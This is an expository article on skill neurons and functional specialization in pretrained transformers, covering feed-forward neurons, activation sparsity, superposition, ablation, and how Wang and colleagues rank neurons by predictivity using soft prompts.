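# Skill neurons and functional specialization in pretrained transformers

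## Neurons, skills and three meanings of specialization

A skill neuron is a single unit inside a pretrained language model whose activity predicts the answer to one kind of task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) coined the name in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* after finding such units in RoBERTa, a model with 110 million parameters that nobody had designed to contain them. Functional specialization is the broader phenomenon in which a neuron or group of neurons serves one function more than others. If a model's skills are located in identifiable neurons, engineers could in principle inspect or remove them one at a time. It is hard to establish whether skills are located this way, partly because researchers use the word "specialized" for findings of quite different strength.

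### The feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes the residual stream as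 a shared channel that every part reads from and writes to.

The neurons of interest here are in the feed-forward part, which computes

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ + b₁)V + b₂

where x is one token's vector, with d numbers in it. K and V are weight matrices with m rows of d numbers each, b₁ and b₂ are constants called biases, and f is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The original transformer uses ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It has d = 512 and m = 2,048, and a hidden layer four times as wide as the token vector is still typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

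Write Kᵢ and Vᵢ for row i of each matrix. The formula then falls apart into m separate terms:

FFN(x) = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₘVₘ + b₂, where aᵢ = f(x·Kᵢ + b₁ᵢ)

Each term corresponds to one neuron. The neuron's input weights Kᵢ determine what it responds to, since x·Kᵢ is large when the token's vector x points in the direction of Kᵢ. The neuron multiplies its output weights Vᵢ by its activation on that token, aᵢ, and adds the result to the residual stream.

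Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what such neurons respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 of them per layer. They drew 160 neurons at random and asked graduate students to read the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that breaks off inside a time range, and one in layer 16 to sentences about television shows. On the output side, one neuron in layer 15 pushed the model towards the word "part", which was the actual next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. This neuron was unusual, because even in the upper layers, the word a neuron promoted most matched the next word of its most activating text only about 3.5% of the time.

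*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) instead uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the token's vector, and the models it studies have 768 of these per layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if one transforms a word's vector with a random invertible matrix and undoes the change in the weights that follow, the model computes the same outputs with entirely different coordinates. A single coordinate of such a vector therefore has no special standing. The same change can't be made inside the feed-forward part, because f acts on each unit separately. It therefore makes more sense to study feed-forward units individually, though a single unit may still have no clear function.

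Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated feed-forward part, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and its activation is the product of two numbers. The sum over neurons keeps the same form.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompt tuning

Pretraining sets a model's weights by making it predict missing text across a very large corpus, which doesn't need to be labeled with answers to tasks. GPT-style models predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in blanked-out tokens, and T5 restores missing spans of text.

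Standard fine-tuning continues training on labelled examples of a task and changes all the weights, so each task needs its own copy of the model. For the largest T5, each copy has 11 billion weights.

Prompt tuning changes none of the model's weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, place a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the input's vectors. Gradient descent adjusts only these vectors until the frozen model produces the right label word. The vectors need not correspond to any words, and a five-vector prompt for the largest T5 contains only 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning performed worse than fine-tuning in smaller models but matched it at 11 billion parameters.

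Prompt tuning is attractive for studying neurons because it freezes the model's weights, so every neuron keeps its original input and output weights. Wang and colleagues find their skill neurons by reading activations at the positions of the soft prompt. Those activations still depend on the prompt, so a good score reflects both the neuron and the prompt.

### Skills and stored facts

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built separate tests for skills and facts. A skill, such as judging whether "the plot sags and never recovers" is praise or complaint, has to work on sentences the model has never seen, whereas a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, only has to be stored. They tested skills with labelled classification tasks, including sentiment classification. For facts, they took true statements from the database Wikidata, swapped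 the subject or object in some of them, and checked whether a neuron's activation separated true statements from false ones.

The division between neurons for tasks and neurons for facts is imperfect. Neurons in the top 1% for a task were also in the top 1% for a type of fact more often than in a model with random weights, and the same authors admit that their classification of functions is coarse. The division is still worth keeping because much of the work on individual neurons concerns facts, and finding where a model stores a country's capital is little evidence of where, or whether, it stores the ability to judge sentiment.

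### Prediction, need and exclusive need

A report that a neuron is specialized for a task can amount to any of three claims:

1. Prediction: the neuron's activation predicts the task's answer.
2. Need: the model does the task worse without the neuron.
3. Exclusive need: the model does this task worse without the neuron, and other tasks as well as before.

A hypothetical neuron in the ninth layer of a model has an average activation of 2.0 on favourable reviews and 0.5 on unfavourable ones. Its activation clearly predicts whether a review is favourable, because guessing "favourable" whenever it exceeds 1.2 is right 90% of the time, close to the model's own 92%.

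If we remove the neuron and run the test again, accuracy may well stay at 92%, because forty other neurons carry the same information or because no later layer uses this neuron's output. In that case, the neuron predicts the answer but isn't necessary for the model's accuracy on the test.

Suppose instead that accuracy falls to 75%, so that need holds too. The neuron might have been responding to words like "not" and "hardly", which matter for many tasks besides judging reviews. Removing it might also lower the model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence contradicts another, from 85% to 70%, and exclusive need would then fail. If accuracy had stayed the same on contradiction and every other task the experimenter tried, the results would have supported exclusive need. They could not have proved it, because an experimenter can only try a finite number of tasks.

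A neuron can also be necessary without being predictive. If its activation is 2.0 on every input, it predicts nothing, but later layers may still depend on its constant contribution.

These differences appear in real models. Antverg and Belinkov used three methods to rank the coordinates of two multilingual models by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. For each ranking, they trained a small classifier to predict the attribute from the top-ranked coordinates alone, and they altered those coordinates to see whether the model's output changed. The ranking that gave the best predictions from small sets was not the one whose coordinates the model used most. In multilingual BERT, the coordinates the model used most usually came from a simple ranking by differences in average value, which had been a mediocre predictor.

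Their figures also bear on exclusive need. When they shifted 50 coordinates towards the values typical of the other gender in Spanish, the model got 49% of the words wrong. For 37% of the words, it produced the same word in the other gender, as intended, and for the remaining 12% it made other errors. These results concern coordinates and grammatical attributes rather than feed-forward neurons and tasks, so the numbers don't carry over, but both kinds of test are still needed.

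The results also depend on how one measures predictivity. Wang and colleagues perturbed RoBERTa's neurons in order of a "selectivity index" from earlier work, and the model lost no more accuracy than when they perturbed neurons at random. The losses were much larger when they ordered the neurons by their own measure of predictivity.

### Ablation and pruning

The standard test of whether a neuron is needed is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with another value to see what the model loses. Because the layer's output is a sum over neurons, replacing aᵢ with a′ changes that output by exactly (a′ − aᵢ)Vᵢ. Later layers may react in many ways, but the initial change always lies along the neuron's own output weights. The choice of a′ varies.

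| Form | Replacement value a′ | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model needs anything the neuron writes |
| Average | The neuron's mean activation over a dataset | Whether the model needs the neuron's variation from input to input |
| Value from another input | Its activation on, say, an unfavourable review | Whether the difference between the two inputs passes through this neuron |
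| Added noise | aᵢ plus a random number | Whether the model tolerates a blurred signal |

These interventions can give different results for the same neuron. The neuron with a constant activation of 2.0 looks important under zero ablation but irrelevant under average ablation, which leaves its value unchanged. Zero is also an unusual value for a neuron that is never near zero in ordinary use, and this may explain part of the damage from zeroing it. Wang and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to test whether neurons were needed. In the Spanish example, Antverg and Belinkov found that zeroing 50 coordinates gave 1% errors, while shifting them gave 49%.

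Pruning permanently removes neurons, which makes the model smaller. To prune neuron i, an engineer deletes row i from K and V and the matching entry of b₁. A variant first fixes the neuron's activation at its mean. The term aᵢVᵢ is then the same for every input, so it can be added to the bias b₂ and the neuron can be deleted. Wang and colleagues did this to 98% of the neurons in nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers, keeping the 2% that best predicted the task.

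### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and that changing that activation affect what the model does with both. The model uses such a neuron for more than one thing, which is close to the opposite of exclusive need. Polysemantic neurons appear to be common. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match a single clean feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. The students in Geva and colleagues' study found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, although some may have been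 related.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks. One network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

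Sharing causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference is a smaller problem when features are rare. If two features each occur independently on one token in a hundred, they occur together on one in ten thousand.

This complicates the search for skill neurons in two ways. First, a neuron that helps with sentiment may also help with dates. Ablating it then damages both skills, so it is not needed exclusively for either. Second, a single feature may be spread over many neurons, each of which weakly predicts the answer. No single neuron is then necessary, so ablating them one at a time would not reveal that the model depends on the group.

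It is unclear how far real models work like this. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result in which random initial weights produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features, so a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily mean that the model had too few neurons. It also cites experiments in which early layers packed many features together while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level ones.

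The small networks also allow some specialization. When features were common, the most important ones each got a dimension to themselves. If larger models follow this pattern, a skill that a model uses on much of its input is more likely to have its own neurons than a fact it uses once in a million tokens. But five features in two dimensions are weak evidence for this, since even Geva and colleagues' fairly modest model had 65,536 neurons.

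## How few neurons are active at once, and what that shows

On any one token, most neurons in a trained transformer's feed-forward layers have an activation of zero or close to it, a property called activation sparsity. Sparsity makes specialization plausible but doesn't establish it, because counting active neurons doesn't show whether different tasks activate different ones. If a film review and an arithmetic problem activate different small sets of neurons, the two skills may depend on separate parts of the model, but both could also activate the same small set.

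### Exact zeros in ReLU models

Sparsity is easiest to measure in models that use ReLU, because inactive neurons output exactly zero. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) counted these zeros in T5 models they had fine-tuned on language tasks. In T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. Few neurons in the human brain fire at once either, so they asked whether transformers also have functional partitions, and looked for them by grouping neurons that are often active together.

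*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measured sparsity across many more models. Its main example is T5-Base, which has 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Before training, about 50% of its activations were non-zero, since random weights produce positive and negative numbers about equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

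Activations are also sparse in other transformers. ViT, which classifies images, had 6.3% non-zero activations on average, and two BERT models had under 10%. T5 was as sparse on new text as on its training text, and fine-tuning it to answer questions changed its sparsity little. In both T5 and ViT, the first and last few layers were less sparse than those in between.

Larger models tended to be sparser. Li and colleagues varied depth and width separately in T5 to see which was responsible. In a 32-layer version, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, a level that no layer of the shallower versions reached. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of neurons active per token, although the number rose. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found the same effect of width in small GPT-style models.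 But they found no clear trend in the share of neurons active per token across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers, so the effect of depth is less certain.

### Why training makes neurons inactive

None of these models was trained with a penalty on active neurons, so something else must explain the sparsity. Natural images and sensible labels contain regularities, and one possible explanation is that a network may be able to represent each regularity with a few active neurons.

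Li and colleagues tested this by training ViT on data without such regularities. Every layer still had under 10% of its neurons active when they replaced all the labels with random ones, and also when they replaced the images with random pixels. In both experiments the model could in principle memorize the fixed set of examples, so they also trained it on randomly generated images with random labels, never using the same image twice. This raised the share of active neurons in the middle layers to roughly 10% to 20%, still far below the 50% in an untrained model.

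The result on endless random data matters most for the question of specialization. Most of the model's neurons became inactive even though it had no skill to acquire, since the labels were unrelated to the images and no image appeared twice.

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training process itself, and they support this with an argument about gradients. Take the last two steps of a network, where neuron i receives the number pᵢ, its activation is aᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ), and the network's output is a₁V₁ + … + aₘVₘ. Let y be the target, and let the loss be half the squared distance between output and target. If neuron i is active, the slope of the loss with respect to pᵢ is

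(a₁V₁ + … + aₘVₘ − y)·Vᵢ = aᵢ‖Vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(Vⱼ·Vᵢ) − y·Vᵢ

Before training, the output weights are random and average zero, and the weights of different neurons are unrelated. The sum over the other neurons therefore averages zero, and so does y·Vᵢ, because random weights have no relation to the target. That leaves aᵢ‖Vᵢ‖², which is positive. On average, a higher pᵢ therefore means a higher loss, so gradient descent pushes pᵢ down.

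Intuitively, a neuron with random output weights only adds noise to the output, and making the neuron less active reduces that noise. If the neuron is already inactive, the slope is zero, because a small change in pᵢ leaves the activation at zero. So the first step of training tends to push active neurons towards zero without pushing inactive ones back up. The argument works for any target, including a random one, and Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss function that language models normally use.

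The proof covers only the last hidden layer at the first training step. After that step, the output weights depend on the targets, and y·Vᵢ no longer averages zero. A neuron whose output weights point towards the right answer can then reduce the loss by becoming more active. The measurements still fit the argument over a longer period. In T5, the share of active neurons kept falling for some time before it levelled off, and in BERT the average input to the neurons moved from zero to negative values during training.

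*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out the same limits and proposes an explanation meant to cover deep networks and later training. It relies on training noise and on flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. Flatness and sparsity might occur together because changing Vᵢ in the term aᵢVᵢ has no effect on the output when aᵢ is zero. It is still unclear how much each mechanism contributes, but neither requires the model to divide its skills among its neurons.

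### Gated models, where almost nothing is exactly zero

Most recent language models have gated neurons rather than ReLU ones. The commonest type is SwiGLU, in which a neuron's activation is

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ)·uᵢ, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are the dot products of the token's vector with the neuron's two sets of input weights. ReLU turns −3 into 0, whereas SiLU turns it into about −0.14. With SiLU, the neuron's activation is exactly zero only if gᵢ or uᵢ is zero, which almost never happens.

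Most activations are nevertheless small. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that the distribution of a gated neuron's activations in Gemma 3 4B has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same shape for a layer of Qwen3-8B.

How often a neuron counts as active can depend heavily on the activation cutoff. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small, an older model with a smooth activation function but no gate, that is active on 70.9% of tokens at a cutoff of 0.1 but only 11.3% at a cutoff of 1.0. Its activations form a large cluster around 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, so the two cutoffs pick out different behaviour and neither is simply wrong.

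Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead define sparsity by its effect on the model. For each token and layer, they keep the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the layer's total, and set the others to zero. For example, if a layer's activations were 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, their absolute values would total 10. With p = 0.8, only 5 and −3 would be kept, and the sparsity would be 60%. They apply the same p to all layers and measure the model's average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reading and common sense for a range of p values. The critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

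The table gives critical sparsity, in percent, from applying the rule to the neurons' activations. Instruction-tuned models are versions trained further to follow requests.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 59 | 63 |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69 | 79 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74 | 84 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44 | 45 |
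| LLaMA3.2-3B | 8,192 | 50 | 58 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 14,336 | 52 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 47 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11,008 | 71 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 72 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 66 | 69 |

Critical sparsity rises with model size in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen the trend is erratic, and the 3B model is well above the 7B one. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect this is partly because Qwen's depth and width don't increase together. Instruction tuning raises critical sparsity in the larger Gemma and Llama models but has mixed effects in Qwen.

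None of these models is nearly as sparse as T5 by this measure. The pretrained Gemma3-27B needs about 26% of its neurons on a typical token, or roughly 5,600 per layer. The comparison is loose because removing T5's zeros doesn't affect the loss, while critical sparsity depends on how much loss one tolerates and on the rule for choosing neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds. Liu and colleagues kept the largest 30% of activations in each layer and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

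The result also depends on which part of the neuron one measures. For LLaMA3.1-8B, critical sparsity is 52% for the full activation but only 28% for the gate value SiLU(gᵢ) alone. Engineers often select neurons by the gate anyway because, as *SGA-Sparse* (2026) explains, computing the full activation already takes most of the work they hope to skip. *ExpertWeaver* (2026), for example, uses gate values to switch off half the neurons in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The full activation is better for studying specialization because it determines how much the neuron adds to the residual stream.

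T5's layer pattern doesn't hold reliably in other models. In LLaDA-8B, which generates a whole passage in parallel over many steps, critical sparsity was highest in the earliest and latest layers and slightly lower in the middle layers, the reverse of T5. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 separate feed-forward blocks called experts, eight of which process any given token. The experts' average critical sparsity was fairly stable across layers, but some individual experts were much sparser than their neighbours.

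Some recent models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses the square of ReLU. The deliberately sparse models in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) have fewer than 30 non-zero neurons per layer on average, though the highest count in a layer is often more than ten times that layer's average.

### Two tasks in a layer of 3,072 neurons

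If a neuron's activation is exactly zero on every token of a task, zero ablation changes nothing, so the model doesn't need that neuron for the task. If every neuron were active on every token, removing any of them would alter the layer's output on every task, at least slightly. Sparsity therefore makes it easier for a neuron to be needed for only one task, because it can contribute nothing to the others. This holds only approximately in gated models, where a small activation can still matter if the neuron's output weights are large.

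But sparsity doesn't show that a model uses this opportunity. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons, as in T5-Base, and each of two tasks uses 3% of them, or about 92. If the two sets were chosen independently at random, they would share 92 × 92 / 3,072 neurons on average, or about 3, and the Jaccard index would be about 1.5%. The tasks could also use exactly the same 92 neurons, for an index of 100%, or have none in common. In all of these cases, 97% of the layer's neurons are inactive on each task.

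Even a tiny overlap would be weak evidence by itself, because random sets also tend to overlap slightly, and about 6% of random pairs would share no neurons. Running one of the tasks again on new examples would be more informative. If most of the same 92 neurons were active again, the task would have a stable set, but if only three were, the first set would have depended largely on the examples used. Even a stable set might reflect the subject matter rather than the skill. Film reviews contain words like "plot" and sums contain digits, so different neurons may respond to them whether or not the model can judge a review or add.

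Another difficulty is that sparsity is usually measured per token, whereas a task consists of many tokens. Wild and Anderson illustrated this in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer by counting the neurons active on a single token, anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and anywhere in a batch of 16 such sequences.

| Layer | Active per token | Active somewhere in a sequence | Active somewhere in a batch |
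|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers have similar sparsity per token. In the first layer, though, the same neurons are active repeatedly, and 87% of the layer's neurons are never active in the batch. In the last layer, different tokens activate different neurons, and almost all neurons are active at some point. So when 3% or 4% of neurons are active per token, tokens may share many of their active neurons or only a few, in a real model as well as in the arithmetic.

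The definition of "using" a neuron also matters a lot in the last layer. If a task counts as using every neuron that is active at any point in a sequence, it uses 58% of the layer. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of 41%, which could easily be mistaken for a meaningful overlap between two skills.

LLaDA-8B also kept a steady level of sparsity while the set of active neurons changed. When it wrote code, about 80% of its activations were dispensable at every step. Szatkowski and colleagues compared the neurons in use at each step with those in use at the first, and found that the overlap fell rapidly.

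A change in sparsity also doesn't have to mean a change in skills. Li and colleagues trained ViT with a penalty on activations. A moderate penalty reduced the share of active neurons from 5.7% to 3.3%, but lowered image classification accuracy only from 74.9% to 74.6%.

### Neurons that are almost always on, or never on

The 3% average largely reflects different neurons being active on different tokens, rather than the same 3% being active on every token. Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in the first layer of a pretrained T5-Base was active over 409,600 tokens. None were dead (never active), and 99% were active on more than 1% of the tokens. A few were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active on less than 10% of the tokens. The other layers looked similar.

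In Wild and Anderson's first layer, by contrast, about a tenth of the neurons that were active at all in a given sequence were active on at least 95% of its tokens, compared with under 4% in the fifth layer. Most of the first layer's neurons weren't active at all in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The batch was much smaller than the sample from T5, but this doesn't explain the difference. A neuron that is active on 1% of tokens should be active about 82 times in such a batch, so nearly all of T5's neurons would have been active at least once. The learning rate may partly explain the first layer's inactivity, since lowering its peak from 0.003 to 0.001 raised the share of the layer's neurons in use from 13% to 37%.

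Some inactive neurons become active during training. In the last layer, 12% of the neurons were inactive in the first batch and active by the end. Later in training, however, inactive neurons seem to be dispensable. After 50,000 of a million training steps, Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were inactive in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. This made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy, whereas performance collapsed when they did the same to a random 30%.

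Neurons at both extremes distort comparisons between tasks. A neuron that is always on belongs to every task's set, so it raises the overlap between any two tasks. If 46 of the 92 neurons in the earlier example were active on every input and the other 46 varied at random, two unrelated tasks would share about 47 neurons instead of 3. Leaving these neurons out would also be a mistake, because the size of their activation can still carry information. The hypothetical film-review neuron might never be zero, and a count of active neurons would miss that it predicts the answer. Wild and Anderson hypothesize that the first layer of their model works more like this, with information in the sizes of activations on a shared set of neurons, while later layers rely more on which neurons are active.

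Dead neurons can't belong to any task's set, so they raise the overlap expected by chance. If only 13.3% of a 3,072-neuron layer were ever active, as in the first layer of Wild and Anderson's model, both tasks' sets of 92 neurons would come from the same pool of about 409. The sets would then share about 21 neurons by chance alone.

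## Finding skill neurons with soft prompts

Wang and colleagues scored every feed-forward neuron in RoBERTa-base on how well its activation alone predicts a task's labels, which can't be learned from counting active neurons. The model has 36,864 of these neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Perturbing each neuron in turn and measuring how much accuracy the model loses would be more direct, but they judged that this would take too much computation.

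They used seven English datasets of three types:

- **Sentiment.** SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, each favourable or unfavourable. The third dataset comes from a collection that Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, assembled, and its tweets are positive, negative or neutral.
- **Inference.** In MNLI, one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In QNLI, a passage either contains the answer to a question or doesn't.
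- **Topic.** AG News has four topics and DBpedia fourteen, but Wang and colleagues kept only two from each: business and sport in AG News, and companies and athletes in DBpedia.

For each task, the model receives a blank to fill with a label word such as "Positive" or "Negative", then a soft prompt of 127 vectors, then the text.

RoBERTa's attention is bidirectional, so the prompt's positions can collect information from the text that follows them. A neuron's activation at one of these positions can therefore reflect a whole review, so there is no need to combine its activations on separate words. Earlier methods took the average or maximum activation over the words, and on IMDB they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

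### From activations to a ranking

Let a(N, p, x) be the activation of neuron N at prompt vector p when the input is x. The method has four steps.

1. Compute the neuron's baseline, its mean activation over the training set:

   b(N, p) = average of a(N, p, x) over the training inputs

2. On a separate validation set, treat an activation above the baseline as a prediction of label 1 (say, "favourable") and any other activation as a prediction of label 0. Acc(N, p) is the share of these predictions that match the true labels.

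3. Allow for neurons that are more active on label 0:

   Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

4. Train five soft prompts P₁ to P₅ from different random starting values. For each one, keep the neuron's score at its best prompt vector, then average the five scores:

   Pred(N) = ⅕ · Σₖ max over p in Pₖ of Pred(N, p)

The final number is the neuron's predictivity. Wang and colleagues rank all the neurons by predictivity and call the highest-ranked ones "skill neurons". They use no fixed cutoff, so the number of skill neurons depends on the experiment.

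Suppose the validation set consists of ten invented sentences, and that the baselines from the training set are 1.0 for neuron A and 0.6 for neuron B. At one prompt vector, the activations are:

| Sentence | Label | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | Favourable | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| I would happily watch it again. | Favourable | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| The cast is superb. | Favourable | 2.1 | 0.2 |
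| Not a dull minute in it. | Favourable | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Her best work so far. | Favourable | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| The script makes no sense. | Unfavourable | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Two hours I won't get back. | Unfavourable | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Flat jokes and a flatter ending. | Unfavourable | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hardly the masterpiece we expected. | Unfavourable | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| A waste of good actors. | Unfavourable | 0.4 | 0.8 |

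Neuron A's activation is above 1.0 on four of the five favourable sentences and on one unfavourable sentence. It classifies eight of the ten sentences correctly, so Acc and Pred are both 0.8.

Neuron B is above 0.6 on all five unfavourable sentences and one favourable one. If we read "above baseline" as "favourable", the neuron gets only one sentence right, so Acc = 0.1. A neuron that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, so step 3 gives neuron B Pred = 0.9. Wang and colleagues compare such neurons to inhibitory neurons, which also contribute to the brain's functions.

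Suppose neuron B's best score among the 127 vectors of the first prompt is 0.9, and its best scores with the other four prompts are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9. Its predictivity is the average of these five scores, 0.84. If neuron A's five best scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, its predictivity is 0.78, and it ranks below neuron B.

A high score means that the neuron separates the labels with every prompt, but the direction can vary because step 3 applies to each prompt vector separately. The neuron could be more active on favourable reviews with one prompt and on unfavourable reviews with another.

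### Tasks with three labels

A threshold can separate only two classes, so Wang and colleagues split each three-label task into two binary subtasks. For MNLI, they rank neurons once by how well they separate entailment from contradiction and again by how well they separate neutral pairs from all others. For TweetEval, the subtasks are positive against negative and neutral against the rest. They still train the soft prompts on the full task. A set of 100 skill neurons for MNLI contains the top 50 from each ranking.

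To measure accuracy on the full task, they train a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on weighted sums, on the activations of the best neuron for each half of the task.

A useless neuron can also score higher on one half than on the other. According to the documentation of *Skill Neuron*, the code released with the paper, the entailment and contradiction examples are balanced, while the other half labels each pair as neutral or not. If the three labels are equally common, always answering "not neutral" is right two-thirds of the time. A neuron that spikes on a few inputs and is otherwise flat comes close to doing this, because it is below its own average on almost every input. A predictivity of 67% on that half is thus very little evidence that a neuron can identify neutral pairs.

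### One neuron against the whole model

The table compares the accuracy (%) of the prompt-tuned model with that of the top neuron or, for TweetEval and MNLI, the top two neurons and a classifier.

| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Top neuron or pair |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 |
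| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 |

On SST-2 and the other binary tasks, a single neuron's activation predicts the label about as well as the full model does. The MNLI pair comes within about two points of the full model. Single neurons slightly outperform the full model on IMDB and QNLI, but the differences are within the variation between training runs.

TweetEval is a clear exception, although Wang and colleagues describe the neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on all seven tasks. The 14-point gap understates the problem. The test set has 12,284 tweets, of which 5,937 are neutral according to Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019) in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, so always answering "neutral" would be right 48.3% of the time. The model improves on this by 21.7 points and the two neurons by only 7.7, about a third as much.

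Rosenthal and colleagues chose a different main measure, average recall, partly for this reason. It is the share of tweets classified correctly within each class, averaged over the three classes, so always answering "neutral" scores only 33.3%. Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa-base's weights and got an average recall of 71.3%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that tweets are hard to classify for the whole model as well as for its best neurons.

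A neuron in a later layer may also predict a review's label because it responds to a result that earlier layers have already computed, rather than helping to compute it. Methods that score neurons by their effect on the output are better suited to telling these cases apart.

### The best of 36,864 neurons

A neuron unrelated to a balanced two-label task should score about 50% if it is picked in advance, but the best of 36,864 such neurons will score higher by chance. In the ten-sentence example, a neuron with random outputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting every sentence right, so about 36 neurons would be perfect by luck. Another 36 or so would get every sentence wrong, which step 3 also counts as perfect.

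Larger validation sets greatly reduce this effect. IMDB has 5,000 validation reviews, so the accuracy of a neuron that predicts at random has a standard deviation of √(0.25/5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The best of 36,864 independent neurons of this kind would be about four standard deviations above the mean, at nearly 53%. Choosing the best of 127 prompt vectors raises this figure somewhat, and averaging over five prompts lowers it. For SST-2, with 13,470 validation examples, the best random neuron would reach about 52%. The effect of chance on selection is far too small to explain scores above 90%.

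A model with random weights is still a better comparison than 50%, because its best neuron has been through the same selection. Unlike the coin-toss calculation, it also accounts for neurons that happen to respond to words more common under one label. Some neurons will do this because even random weights turn different words into different numbers. The best neurons in untrained models reached 58.0% on IMDB and 62.7% on AG News, well above what lucky guessing would produce.

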